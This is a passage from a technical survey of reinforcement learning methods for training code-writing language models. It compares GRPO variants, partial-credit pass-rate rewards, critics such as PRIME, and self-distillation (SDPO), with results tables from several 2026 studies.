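| GRPO, groups of 8 | 14.7% | 44.8% | 5.8 hours |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 17.7% | 50.7% | 9.6 hours |
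| GRPO with revised attempts | 18.1% | 53.5% | 7.2 hours |

The revised attempts beat the larger groups by only 0.4 points when the model had one attempt, but they took less time. Groups of 16 did help, which shows that some problems were still solvable after 32 failures.

Because the method steers towards a known answer, the adjusted numbers could encode that answer without any valid reasoning. The researchers guard against this by restricting each adjusted token to a blend of real ones. Without the restriction, the trained model scored 3.8 percent, far below its score before training. Checking the final answer was evidently not enough to keep bad examples out. Applying the method to code would raise another problem, since the known answer in these experiments is usually a number, while in programming it would be a whole program.

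### Does the skill last without the help?

The main objection to prefixes and hints is that a model may learn to finish solutions without learning to start them. In the `longest_run` example, a prefix that ends at `else` already contains the decision to compare neighbouring characters. The model practises choosing between `0` and `1`, but it doesn't practise avoiding its real mistake, counting characters, until the prefix is much shorter. Beliaev makes a similar point about heavily prefixed problems, where a 50 percent success rate measures only how well the model completes the short remainder.

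Still, the gains in these experiments appeared in unaided tests. On Beliaev's held-out problems, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 32.8 to 56.3 percent, compared with 35.1 percent after GRPO. Single-attempt accuracy reached 44.8 percent even when training never forced the prefixes to shrink to zero length. After training, a single attempt solved about 17 percent of the problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. These experiments used small models and mathematics problems, so they are weaker evidence about long programs, where the initial choice of algorithm may matter more.

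For code, the closest evidence comes from complete demonstrations by a stronger model. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to repair bugs in software repositories. In a trial with four attempts per bug, all four attempts failed in 47 of 63 groups. The stronger model solved 17 of those 47 at least once. After brief supervised training on the stronger model's solutions, the agent had both passes and failures, the mixture GRPO needs, on three of five bugs it had always failed before.

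In the full experiment, the agent alternated between copying demonstrations for bugs it couldn't repair and reinforcement learning on those it sometimes could. The table compares this with copying alone:

| Training | SWE-bench Pro (repository repair) | TerminalBench 2.1 (command-line tasks, not used in training) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Copying the stronger model | 30.8% | 9.8% |
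| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 31.7% | 17.2% |

Copying alone accounted for most of the improvement in repair but didn't carry over to the unfamiliar tasks. The two methods used different training tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. It does suggest that demonstrations are more useful for obtaining the first successes than as the whole of the training.

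### When nobody has a solution

Prefixes need a worked solution, the hint writer needs a reference, and LatentRevise needs the right answer. Software projects can supply many of these solutions, since a merged bug fix comes with its code and developers can create new bugs whose fix they know. But a program that nobody has written yet may have tests and no solution, and developers often want help most with such programs. A stronger model can supply some of the missing solutions, though in the trial by Liang and colleagues the stronger model failed all four attempts on 30 of the 47 bugs.

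Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, use hints that can be written without a known solution. A small language model names two possible strategies for each problem, such as "generating functions", and nobody checks whether they are right. On average, half the attempts get one of these strategies in the prompt. To help what the model learns carry over to prompts without hints, an extra term in the training loss raises the probability of the successful attempts, and lowers that of the failed ones, given the original prompt.

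With eight attempts per problem, the method averaged 48.9 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.4 percent for GRPO with eight attempts and 48.7 percent with 32. It also beat GRPO on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, even when GRPO had 64 attempts. Randomly chosen strategies worked better than the ones ranked best, which suggests that the benefit came from more varied attempts. Naming a strategy can help when a model is able to use it but rarely does, but the attempts will still fail if the model can't carry it out.

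## Does credit for passing some of the tests help?

Pass-rate reward gives failing programs credit for the tests they pass. It uses test results the developer already has, so it needs no hints, stored solutions or extra attempts.

Suppose a group of 16 attempts at `longest_run` contains eight copies of the counting program and eight of the off-by-one program. Binary reward gives this group no signal. Pass-rate reward gives the counting programs 0.8 and the off-by-one programs 0.2, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1 and −1.

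This update favours the wrong method. If the model writes the loop in half of its attempts but gets the end of the fifth line right in only one in 500 of those, p is 0.001. If training then halves the share of loops, p halves too, even though the average pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.65. Whether pass-rate reward helps in practice depends on how often real tests are like these five.

### How much signal partial credit adds

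Partial credit gives far more groups a signal. In *VeRPO*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that could revise its program over several turns. Under binary reward, 60 to 70 percent of its groups gave no signal, compared with less than 25 percent under their form of partial credit. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to repair software and found a signal in 47.9 percent of groups with binary reward and 75.1 percent with a weighted pass rate.

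Both rewards also have the same ideal result, a model that passes every test every time. Short of that ideal, they can differ widely. If a problem has K tests and the average pass rate is 1 − δ, then the chance of failing at least one test is at most Kδ, so

p ≥ 1 − Kδ.

With five tests and an average pass rate of 0.95, the probability p that an attempt passes every test must be at least 0.75. With 100 tests and an average pass rate of 0.99, p could still be zero, because every attempt might fail exactly one test.

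### Weights, stages and warm-ups

*MiMo* (2025), a technical report on a 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi, describes two scoring schemes meant to improve on the plain fraction of tests passed. Both borrow from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students that divides each problem into subtasks and awards points for each one. The developers had several models attempt every problem, then sorted the tests into difficulty levels by how often the models passed them. Under the strict scheme, a program earns a level's points only if it passes every test at that level and at all easier levels. Under the soft scheme, each test is worth an equal share of its level's points.

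For `longest_run`, suppose the first four tests form an easy level worth 0.4 and `"aabaa"` forms a hard level worth 0.6. The counting program scores 0.4 under either scheme, while the off-by-one program scores 0 under the strict scheme and 0.1 under the soft one. The counting program still scores higher, though by less than before. No set of positive weights could reverse this order, because the counting program passes every test that the off-by-one program passes, and three more.

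*SecureCodeRL* adds credit for steps that come before passing any test. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, examined failures on contest problems and estimated that about 60 percent of the failing programs printed the wrong output and 25 percent printed nothing. Some had computed a value and simply never printed it. Their score separates these cases:

| What the program does | Score |
|---|---|
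| Does not parse as Python | 0 |
| Parses | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

A program that always prints 0 therefore earns at least 0.6. The stages stop making a difference once a model can write programs that run and print. If every attempt in a group reaches the last stage, the scores are the pass rates multiplied by 0.4, plus 0.6, so GRPO's advantages are the same as for plain pass-rate reward.

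There is little evidence for the staged score. Sijwali and Saha trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model and tested it on 20 problems. The share of programs that parsed rose from 45 to 60 percent in their best run but fell to 15 and 25 percent in two others. In the best run, the number of problems on which the model passed at least one test rose from zero to one. They did not do a run with binary reward for comparison.

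Other substitutes for the test result can be unreliable. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) rewarded a model called DiffuCoder for writing programs similar to a reference. After training on hard problems, the model's HumanEval score rose from 65.2 to 68.9 percent. But it scored only 7.1 percent on LiveCodeBench, which has less familiar problems, compared with 12.6 percent after training on easy problems.

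A third approach is to warm up with pass-rate reward and then switch to binary reward. The model can learn from partial successes while full ones are rare, and the binary stage should correct any bad habits. DELTA used this warm-up successfully on synthetic programming tasks.

### A controlled comparison

Li and colleagues tested whether pass-rate reward produces a better model in the end. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers, and LiveCodeBench. Each run lasted 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 attempts at each, which adds up to about 786,000 attempts. Apart from the reward, the settings were the same in each comparison. The table shows the results on 403 held-out problems:

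| Model and method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Pass-rate reward gave no reliable gain on the first attempt, and with 16 attempts it scored about two points lower than binary reward in every row. That gap is small. In the first comparison, 15 test problems were solved only by the model trained with binary reward and 8 only by the model trained with pass-rate reward. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. But the gap favored binary reward in all four comparisons.

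The first model also learned to solve nearly the same problems with either reward. After GRPO, the two versions agreed on 97 percent of the training problems. Both solved 2,650 at least once, neither solved 774, and only one version solved the other 97. If partial credit had helped the model solve problems that it could not solve with binary reward, that last group should have been much larger.

Pass-rate reward sped up the early part of training under GRPO, though much less under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences between failing attempts. If 15 attempts pass 80 of 100 tests and one passes 81, that one gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as if it were the only fully correct program in the group. A developer who can only do a short run might still benefit from the faster start.

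Li and colleagues also tried two of the refinements on the first model with GRPO. Weighting tests by difficulty gave 40.4 percent with one attempt and 55.3 percent with 16. Using the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 updates, then switching to binary reward, gave 40.6 and 57.8 percent, almost the same as using binary reward throughout. Their difficulty weights only approximate those in *MiMo*, whose developers did not publish all the details. They also did not tune the training settings separately for each reward.

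### Why the extra signal did not lead to correct programs

The pass rates varied within groups. For the first model, 77.5 percent of the groups whose pass rates differed had at least three different values. Li and colleagues therefore looked at the direction of the updates, using an early checkpoint from a run with pass-rate reward.

They chose 392 problems on which all 16 attempts had failed but a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had found a correct program. For each problem they made one small update from the failed attempts and measured whether the correct program became more likely. With θ for the model's weights, η for a small step size, A_i for the advantage of attempt y_i and y* for the correct program, this probe update is

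θ′ = θ + η Σ A_i ∇log p(y_i)

and the shift towards the correct program is

shift = log p(y*) under θ′ − log p(y*) under θ.

The researchers used the correct program only to measure the shift and did not train the model on it. If pass-rate reward were leading the model towards correct programs, the shift should have been clearly positive, but it was close to zero. When they added a rewritten version of the correct program to the group, the shift became noticeably positive under both rewards.

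The near-zero result has a simple mathematical interpretation. For a small step,

shift ≈ η Σ A_i k_i, where k_i = ∇log p(y_i) · ∇log p(y*).

The number k_i measures how much making attempt i more likely also makes the correct program more likely. GRPO's advantages add up to zero, so if every failed attempt had the same k_i, their contributions would cancel. The shift is positive only when attempts with higher pass rates also tend to have higher k_i. In the `longest_run` group, attempts with higher pass rates tend to have lower k_i if the correct program is the loop version, because the off-by-one programs share almost all of that version's text but have the negative advantages.

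Li and colleagues also updated the model separately on each attempt in 20 randomly chosen groups. In many of these groups, some updates made the correct program more likely and others made it less likely, so their effects largely cancelled out when combined.

The probe is limited because it follows a single update and measures the probability of only one correct program, while a problem usually has many. An update towards the `groupby` version of `longest_run` would raise p without making the loop version more likely. The probe is convincing mainly because the full training runs are consistent with it.

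### When a wrong approach scores higher

One problem in the study shows how a pass rate can mislead. The program is given a grid of whole numbers and must replace each number with the remainder when the product of all the others is divided by 12345.

The brute-force approach multiplies all the numbers together, then divides by each one and takes the remainder. This is correct if no number is zero, but the product of a grid of 10,000 nine-digit numbers can have 90,000 digits, and the program has to divide it 10,000 times. One such attempt passed 84 percent of the tests before it ran out of time.

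Taking the remainder earlier would keep the numbers small, but the division would then give wrong answers. For the two numbers 3 and 4115, the full product is 12345, whose remainder is 0. The right answers are 4115 and 3, but dividing 0 by either number gives 0. A good solution avoids division. For each position, it multiplies the product of the numbers before that position by the product of the numbers after it, taking remainders along the way.

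Getting from the brute-force program to this solution requires a different algorithm. Another attempt in the same group was closer to a correct solution but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. Pass-rate reward therefore pushed the model towards brute force and away from the more useful attempt. An olympiad would also reasonably give brute force partial marks, since it solves the small cases. But those marks are for ranking contestants, and rewarding the slow method doesn't make the fast one easier to find.

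To see how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed attempt with the correct program. The model labelled an attempt helpful if it was close to the correct program and fixable with a small change, and harmful if it used a different algorithm, was too slow or relied on tricks that fitted the tests. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both kinds of attempt, and in 116 of those (36.5 percent) the best harmful attempt passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of the 392, at least one harmful attempt had a positive advantage while a helpful one had a negative advantage.

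These labels depend on the judge. When the researchers varied the instructions and also used GPT-5.4 as the judge, the first figure stayed between 28.8 and 37.4 percent, but the second ranged from 21.5 to 57.5 percent. The second is also a loose measure, since one attempt of each kind is enough for a group of 16 to count as a conflict. In almost two thirds of the 318 problems, the best helpful attempt scored at least as high as the best harmful one. Pass rate gives some information about which attempts are close to correct, but it is wrong often enough to weaken the updates.

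### Does VeRPO contradict this result?

Wang and colleagues report clear gains from partial credit. Their method gives more weight to tests that the model currently fails, and less to tests that resemble many others in difficulty. If ρ_j is the share of programs in the current group that pass test j, its weight is

w_j = e^(−2ρ_j) / N_j,

where N_j is roughly the number of tests with a pass rate similar to that of test j. More precisely, N_j = Σ exp(−(ρ_j − ρ_i)²/2σ²), with the sum running over all tests i and σ equal to half the standard deviation of the pass rates. A program's partial credit is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes.

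Dividing by N_j matters a great deal. In an example from the paper, a problem has 100 easy tests with a pass rate of 0.95 and 10 hard tests with a pass rate of 0.20. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

| Scoring method | Weight of an easy test | Weight of a hard test | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pass rate | 1/110 | 1/110 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
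| Difficulty weight only | 0.150 | 0.670 | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| Difficulty weight divided by N_j | 0.0015 | 0.067 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

With difficulty weights alone, program A still scores higher because there are so many easy tests. Dividing by N_j makes the 100 easy tests count roughly as one block and the 10 hard tests as another, so program B then scores higher.

The method adds this partial credit to a binary reward for full success and leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In training with revisions, the model can submit up to four programs per problem and sees the test results after each one. Every program gets its own partial credit, and the reward for full success shrinks by 5 percent with each turn.

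Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 7,436 problems with an average of 104 tests each, using 10 attempts per problem. When each attempt was a single program, their method beat GRPO with binary reward by an average of 1.26 points. When attempts included revisions, the average gain was about 3.1 points, and the score on problems from the contest site Codeforces rose from 31.6 to 40.4 percent. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained an average of 3.5 points.

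Their control runs show where the gain with revisions came from. The last column averages the five sets of problems on which they tested every version:

| Training reward | Codeforces | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with binary reward | 31.6% | 51.5% |
| VeRPO without partial credit | 34.7% | 52.5% |
| Plain pass rate only | 33.4% | 51.5% |
| Plain pass rate and full success | 35.8% | 53.1% |
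| Difficulty weights and full success | 35.1% | 52.0% |
| VeRPO's partial credit only | 37.6% | 53.7% |
| Full VeRPO | 40.4% | 55.0% |

About a third of the improvement over GRPO remained when the researchers removed partial credit, so that third must come from the other changes, such as the new normalisation and the preference for fewer turns. Training on plain pass rate alone gave the same average as GRPO, as Li and colleagues found. Adding plain pass rate to the reward for full success gained about half a point over the version without partial credit, and adding difficulty weights without dividing by N_j lost about half a point.

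The two studies agree about plain pass rate and simple difficulty weights. They differ over a reward that Li and colleagues did not try, in which tests of similar difficulty share their weight. The settings differ too. Li and colleagues trained models to write one program per attempt, where VeRPO's advantage was also small.

The larger gain with revisions may come partly from scoring each program separately, not just from partial credit. VeRPO scores every program in a sequence, which indicates which revision helped, while the version without partial credit gives the whole sequence one score. A version with a separate binary reward for each program would distinguish the two effects, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

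### Repository tests make the problem worse

In software repair, most tests pass before the agent starts work. Suppose an issue has one test that exposes the bug and 51 that check existing behaviour. An agent that changes nothing passes 51 of the 52 tests, or 98 percent. One that fixes the bug but makes two of the other tests fail scores lower, at 96 percent.

Xu and colleagues found this effect in training. Under plain pass-rate reward, the average penalty for a patch that did net damage was 3.71 times the average reward for one that made net progress. Patches that left the pass rate unchanged received 58.3 percent of all positive advantages, so the agent was learning to be overly cautious.

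Repeated tests caused a second problem, because a patch could earn a higher pass rate while satisfying fewer requirements. One issue in pandas, a Python library for data analysis, required three behaviours. Three tests checked a set of warnings, one checked which names the library exposed, and one checked that an existing function still worked. Four further tests passed on every patch. Patch A got only the warnings right and passed seven of the nine tests, while Patch B got the other two behaviours right and passed six.

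*CodeLift* corrects for this by treating tests that exactly the same patches pass as one group of tests. It also counts patches with identical results only once. If d_g is the share of these distinct patches that fail test group g, the weight of that group is

w_g = d_g / Σ d_h,

where the sum runs over all test groups. Tests that every patch passes get no weight. In the pandas example, the warnings are worth 0.375, the exposed names 0.375 and the existing function 0.25, so patch A earns 0.375 and patch B earns 0.625.

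Xu and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, with each kind of reward. The table shows the share of tasks solved on one attempt:

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, Python tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.00% | 12.17% |
| Binary | 34.63% | 16.54% |
| Equal balance of new and existing behaviour | 34.45% | 16.92% |
| VeRPO, adapted to software repair | 34.45% | 19.50% |
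| *CodeLift* weights | 35.83% | 19.88% |
| *CodeLift* weights, also scoring intermediate patches | 38.30% | 20.16% |

The table leaves out plain pass rate and fixed difficulty weights because the training runs using them deteriorated so badly that the researchers stopped both early. The third row uses the harmonic mean of the pass rates on new and existing behaviour, which gives an agent no reward for leaving the bug unfixed. This prevented the collapse but hardly improved on binary reward.

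VeRPO's weights tied with binary reward on the first benchmark and beat it by about three points on the second, which has more complex, multi-file tasks. That offers some independent support for the method, though in an adapted form. *CodeLift* weights beat binary reward by 1.2 and 3.3 points. The larger gain on the first benchmark came from also scoring the agent's intermediate patches, which changes credit assignment. Xu and colleagues trained this model only once with each reward, so differences of a point or two could come from chance variation between runs.

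### Keeping partial credit small

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses partial credit mainly to protect against faulty tests. The reward is 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and one tenth of the pass rate in between, so a program that passes only some of the tests always gets less than 0.1.

The effect of this small scale depends on whether the group contains a correct program. The table compares the GRPO advantages for two groups of 16 attempts at `longest_run`:

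| Group and program | Binary | Pass rate | Small partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No correct program** | | | |
| Counting program (8 attempts) | 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Off-by-one program (8 attempts) | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| **One correct program** | | | |
| Correct program (1 attempt) | +3.87 | +1.44 | +3.85 |
| Counting program (8 attempts) | −0.26 | +0.80 | −0.15 |
| Off-by-one program (7 attempts) | −0.26 | −1.12 | −0.38 |

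In the second group, plain pass rate gives the eight counting programs a combined push of 6.4, more than four times the push towards the correct program. Small partial credit avoids this and stays close to binary reward. In the first group, however, multiplying partial credit by one tenth changes nothing, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found similar results for factors between 0.05 and 0.20. Under GRPO, shrinking partial credit therefore helps only when the group contains a correct program.

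The researchers trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on three versions of the same set of contest problems and tested it on LiveCodeBench:

| Tests used in training | Binary reward | With small partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 65.41% | 66.30% |
| New tests, with invalid ones filtered out | 67.84% | 68.39% |
| New tests, without that filter | 66.02% | 67.21% |

The gains are consistent but small, and were largest when the tests contained the most errors. If one test out of 40 is wrong, a correct program fails it and gets no reward under binary scoring. Partial credit rewards the program for the other 39 tests, so it still scores higher than most wrong programs. A manual check suggested that about 10 percent of the tests that passed filtering were invalid.

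This experiment provides less evidence about problems that the model almost never solves. Zhang and colleagues kept only problems that the base model had solved in two to nine of ten trials. If the true chance of solving a problem is at least 20 percent, all eight attempts in a group fail at most 17 percent of the time, so binary reward already gave a signal on most groups.

### When passing more tests means getting closer

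Partial credit is most likely to track progress when the tests cover separate requirements that any correct program must meet. If a feature request asks for three independent behaviours, a patch that gets one right usually needs less work than one that gets none right, and the agent can keep that part while it works on the others. Grouping repeated tests, as *CodeLift* does, helps the score reflect the number of requirements a patch meets. The gains on SWE-bench Pro fit this explanation, although the experiment didn't test it directly.

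In a typical contest problem, by contrast, one algorithm has to handle every input. Most tests are different inputs to that algorithm, so a shortcut can pass many of them without containing any part of the solution. Passing the last few tests may then require a complete rewrite. A program with the right algorithm but an error in every step may pass almost none.

Better weights can correct for one requirement having more tests than another, but they add no information beyond what the tests contain. On the five `longest_run` tests, the weights in *MiMo*, VeRPO and *CodeLift* all give the counting program a higher score than the off-by-one program. A training method would need information from the code itself, or from how the program runs, to score the off-by-one program higher.

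## Can a critic or an error message show where a program went wrong?

To find out where a program went wrong, a training method can use a second network to judge the code. It can also use the text that a failed run produces, which may identify the line that crashed or the input that gave a wrong output.

### Critics that learn from test results

A critic is a network that reads a partly written program and predicts how it will turn out. An early critic for code, in *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), learned to predict whether a program would fail to compile, crash, fail a test or pass every test. Its prediction at each token set that token's weight in the training update, so the tokens of a program no longer shared one score.

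*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a record of which code ran during the tests. If the tests never enter one branch of an `if` statement, that branch can't have affected the result, so training skips its tokens. This rule doesn't need a critic, but it often excludes very little code. For example, every line of the off-by-one program runs on any non-empty string.

A process reward scores the steps of an attempt as well as its result. Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) derived token scores from pass-or-fail verdicts in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, a method known as PRIME. They train a second language model as the judge. If q(z) is the probability that the judge gives to program z, q₀(z) is the probability under a frozen reference model and β is a constant, the score of the program is

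score(z) = β log [q(z) / q₀(z)].

Training raises this score for programs that passed and lowers it for programs that failed. The log-probability of a program is a sum over its tokens, so the score is a sum too, and each token contributes

β log [q(token | earlier tokens) / q₀(token | earlier tokens)].

PRIME uses this term as the token's reward. If misplaced zeros often appear in failing programs, the judge learns to give them a lower probability than the reference model does, and their reward becomes negative. PRIME keeps training the judge on new attempts so that it stays up to date as the programming model changes. Since the judge learns from many problems, it can also give different scores to attempts in a group where every attempt fails.

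The judge still learns only from pass-or-fail results, so it has to infer where each mistake is from patterns across many programs, and it will sometimes be wrong. If a 500-token program has one wrong token and the judge mistakenly flags 2 percent of the correct ones, it flags about ten correct tokens for one real mistake. The programming model may also learn to write code that the judge overrates.

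The other drawback is the extra computation. PRIME has to keep a judge and a reference model in memory, train the judge, and run both on every attempt. VinePPO, the method that restarts the model before and after each step, doesn't need a judge but needs many more generations. With ten steps and eight restarts at each, a single attempt requires 80 further partial attempts.

### Tools that report a location

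Some programming tools report where a fault is, so a network doesn't have to predict its location. In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) used several of these tools to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A grammar checker marks tokens that break Python's syntax. A linter searches code for common mistakes without running it and marks suspicious passages. For robot programs, a simulator reports actions that the robot could not physically perform. The training software traces each finding back to the tokens responsible and adjusts their reward.

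On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the share solved on the first attempt rose from 46.0 to 65.3 percent. The model also wrote programs for 80 robot tasks. Before training, 77 of the programs stopped with a Python error and none completed its task. Afterwards, 11 stopped with an error and 14 completed the task. A model with 7 billion parameters completed 30 without this training.

These gains may not come from the token-level rewards. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues did not train a comparison model that received the same rewards at the end of each program. For the Python problems, they also rewarded programs whose data flow matched a reference. They spread the unit test result evenly over all the code tokens, because a failed test doesn't show where the error is. A linter can't find the error in the off-by-one program either, since `0` and `1` are equally valid Python.

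### Reading the error and scoring the same program again

A failed test does come with text. LeetCode, for example, might report that the input `"aab"` gave 1 when the right output was 2. A programmer could use that to find the mistake, and so can many language models. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, turned this ability into a training signal with a method called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). It works as follows:

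1. The model writes a group of programs for a problem, as in GRPO.
2. The test software runs them and saves the feedback, such as an error type and line number, or the input, output and right output of a failed test.
3. The training software builds a new prompt from the problem and this feedback. If another program in the group passed, the prompt can include that program too.
4. With the new prompt in view, the same model computes probabilities for the tokens of its original program and for the likeliest alternatives at each position. It doesn't write a new program.
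5. Training moves the model's probabilities under the original prompt towards those it gave with the feedback in view.

The model is called the student when it sees only the problem, and the self-teacher when it also sees the feedback. Let x be the problem, f the feedback and y_<t the tokens of the program before position t. The loss is

loss = Σ_t KL( p(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p(· | x, f, y_<t) ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. For distributions P and Q, it equals Σ P(a) log [P(a)/Q(a)], summed over the possible next tokens a, and it is zero if they are identical. Training treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed, so the student moves towards the self-teacher, not the reverse.

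The gradient of this loss has the form of a policy gradient, which makes it easy to compare with GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the two advantages are

GRPO: A = reward − group mean, the same for every token in the program

SDPO: A_t(a) = log [ p(a | x, f, y_<t) / p(a | x, y_<t) ].

A token's SDPO advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely, negative if it makes the token less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. SDPO also assigns advantages to tokens the student could have written but didn't.

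In one example, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, had to write a function that returned all the numbers from 1 to n. It wrote `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the model assigned a lower probability to the part of its code that set the end of the range, while the probabilities of most other tokens hardly changed.

For the off-by-one version of `longest_run`, with invented probabilities and the feedback about `"aab"`, the advantages might look like this:

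| Token | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage, 1 pass in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `for` on the fourth line | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | −0.06 |
| `0` at the end of the fifth line | 0.90 | 0.20 | −1.50 | −0.06 |
| `1` in the same place (not written) | 0.10 | 0.80 | +2.08 | – |
| `return` on the last line | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.06 |

If all 16 attempts were off by one, GRPO's advantages would all be zero, but SDPO's would not change, because they don't depend on the other attempts. Like PRIME's token rewards, SDPO's advantages are logarithms of a ratio between two models' probabilities. PRIME's judge had to learn from thousands of verdicts, whereas SDPO's self-teacher reads the feedback on each program.

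The self-teacher adds little computing time because it only scores an existing program. A network can process all of the program's tokens at once, which is much faster than generating them one by one.

### What the first experiments found

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the 131 problems in version 6 of LiveCodeBench. The model solved 27.9 percent of them before training, 41.2 percent after GRPO and 48.8 percent after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts.

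They also compared different kinds of feedback in shorter runs. The "own solution" in this table is a program from the same group that passed the tests:

| Feedback in the prompt | Self-teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error output only | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Own solution only | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Error output and own solution | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

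With only the error output in the self-teacher's prompt, the model finished slightly below GRPO's 41.2 percent, though GRPO had trained for a third longer. The model clearly beat GRPO only when the prompt could also include a passing program, which isn't available when every attempt in a group fails. Adding the student's original attempt to the prompt made the result worse because it kept the self-teacher close to the student's approach. With the attempt in the prompt, 30 percent of the programs the self-teacher wrote produced the same test output as the attempt, compared with 10 percent without it.

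An error message can also be incomplete. One program written during training had to handle strings of up to 100,000 characters. It crashed because it tried to add up a list of text characters as if they were numbers, and the feedback gave the error type and the line. The program also used a slow method, which was mentioned in the model's own explanation. The feedback included nothing about speed, so the self-teacher would have had to identify that problem without its help.

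The self-teacher is limited by the model's ability to interpret feedback. SDPO's improvement over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and grew with model size. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older model, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Combining the SDPO and GRPO advantages helped the 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

SDPO also needed a stable self-teacher. When the self-teacher always used the student's latest weights, training eventually diverged, and the best score was 36.1 percent. With a slowly updated average of the weights, the best score was 49.3 percent.

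He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, found a way to predict the gain before training. They gave Qwen3-8B six kinds of prompt and measured how much better the self-teacher did than the student at the start. This gap explained about 95 percent of the variation in how much the student improved over 50 updates. However, six data points are limited evidence for a law, and the table above contains an exception. The self-teacher's starting accuracy was almost the same whether it saw only the model's own solution or the error output as well, but the trained students differed by nearly six points.

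### Looking for one solution to one hard problem

The case for using error text is strongest on problems the model has never solved, because GRPO has no passes to learn from. Hübotter and colleagues selected 19 hard LiveCodeBench problems, including nine that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3 percent chance of solving in 64 attempts. They trained a separate copy of the model on each problem, updating it after every 16 attempts and stopping when an attempt passed.

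On the nine hardest problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2 percent of cases. Sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model did so in 41.5 percent of cases, and a long conversation in which the model saw the feedback on its earlier attempts did so in 35.6 percent.

SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as the other methods to reach a 22 percent chance of success on these nine problems, but comparing the methods at that success rate favours SDPO. If each unsuccessful run is counted as 2,750 attempts, SDPO took 1,739 attempts on average and repeated sampling took 2,180, a speed-up of about 1.25 times. Across all 19 problems, SDPO was more than 13 times as fast as repeated sampling on two but slower on eight.

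Even so, the experiment shows that a model can learn something useful before its first success. On 15 of the 19 problems, the self-teacher solved nothing at the start, so the feedback on one attempt wasn't enough to write a correct program, though many small corrections sometimes were. SDPO solved one problem that neither of the other methods solved within 2,750 attempts, and its earliest success on that problem came after 321 attempts.

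### Does the model get better at new problems?

In the main LiveCodeBench experiment, the model trained on the same 131 problems later used to measure its progress. Only half the tests for each problem were available during training, so passing those tests alone wasn't enough to do well. But the model could still learn the solutions to these problems without becoming a better programmer. The same was true with GRPO, so the comparison is a fair test of which method helps a model learn a fixed set of problems faster.

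Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with half the problems held out. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, after 200 updates:

| Model | SDPO, training problems with new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
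| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

With SDPO, the models learned programs that really solved the training problems, since the programs also passed tests the models hadn't seen. But none of the three models improved on new problems with SDPO, whereas all three did with GRPO. SDPO also left the 14-billion-parameter model with fewer distinct solutions to each training problem.

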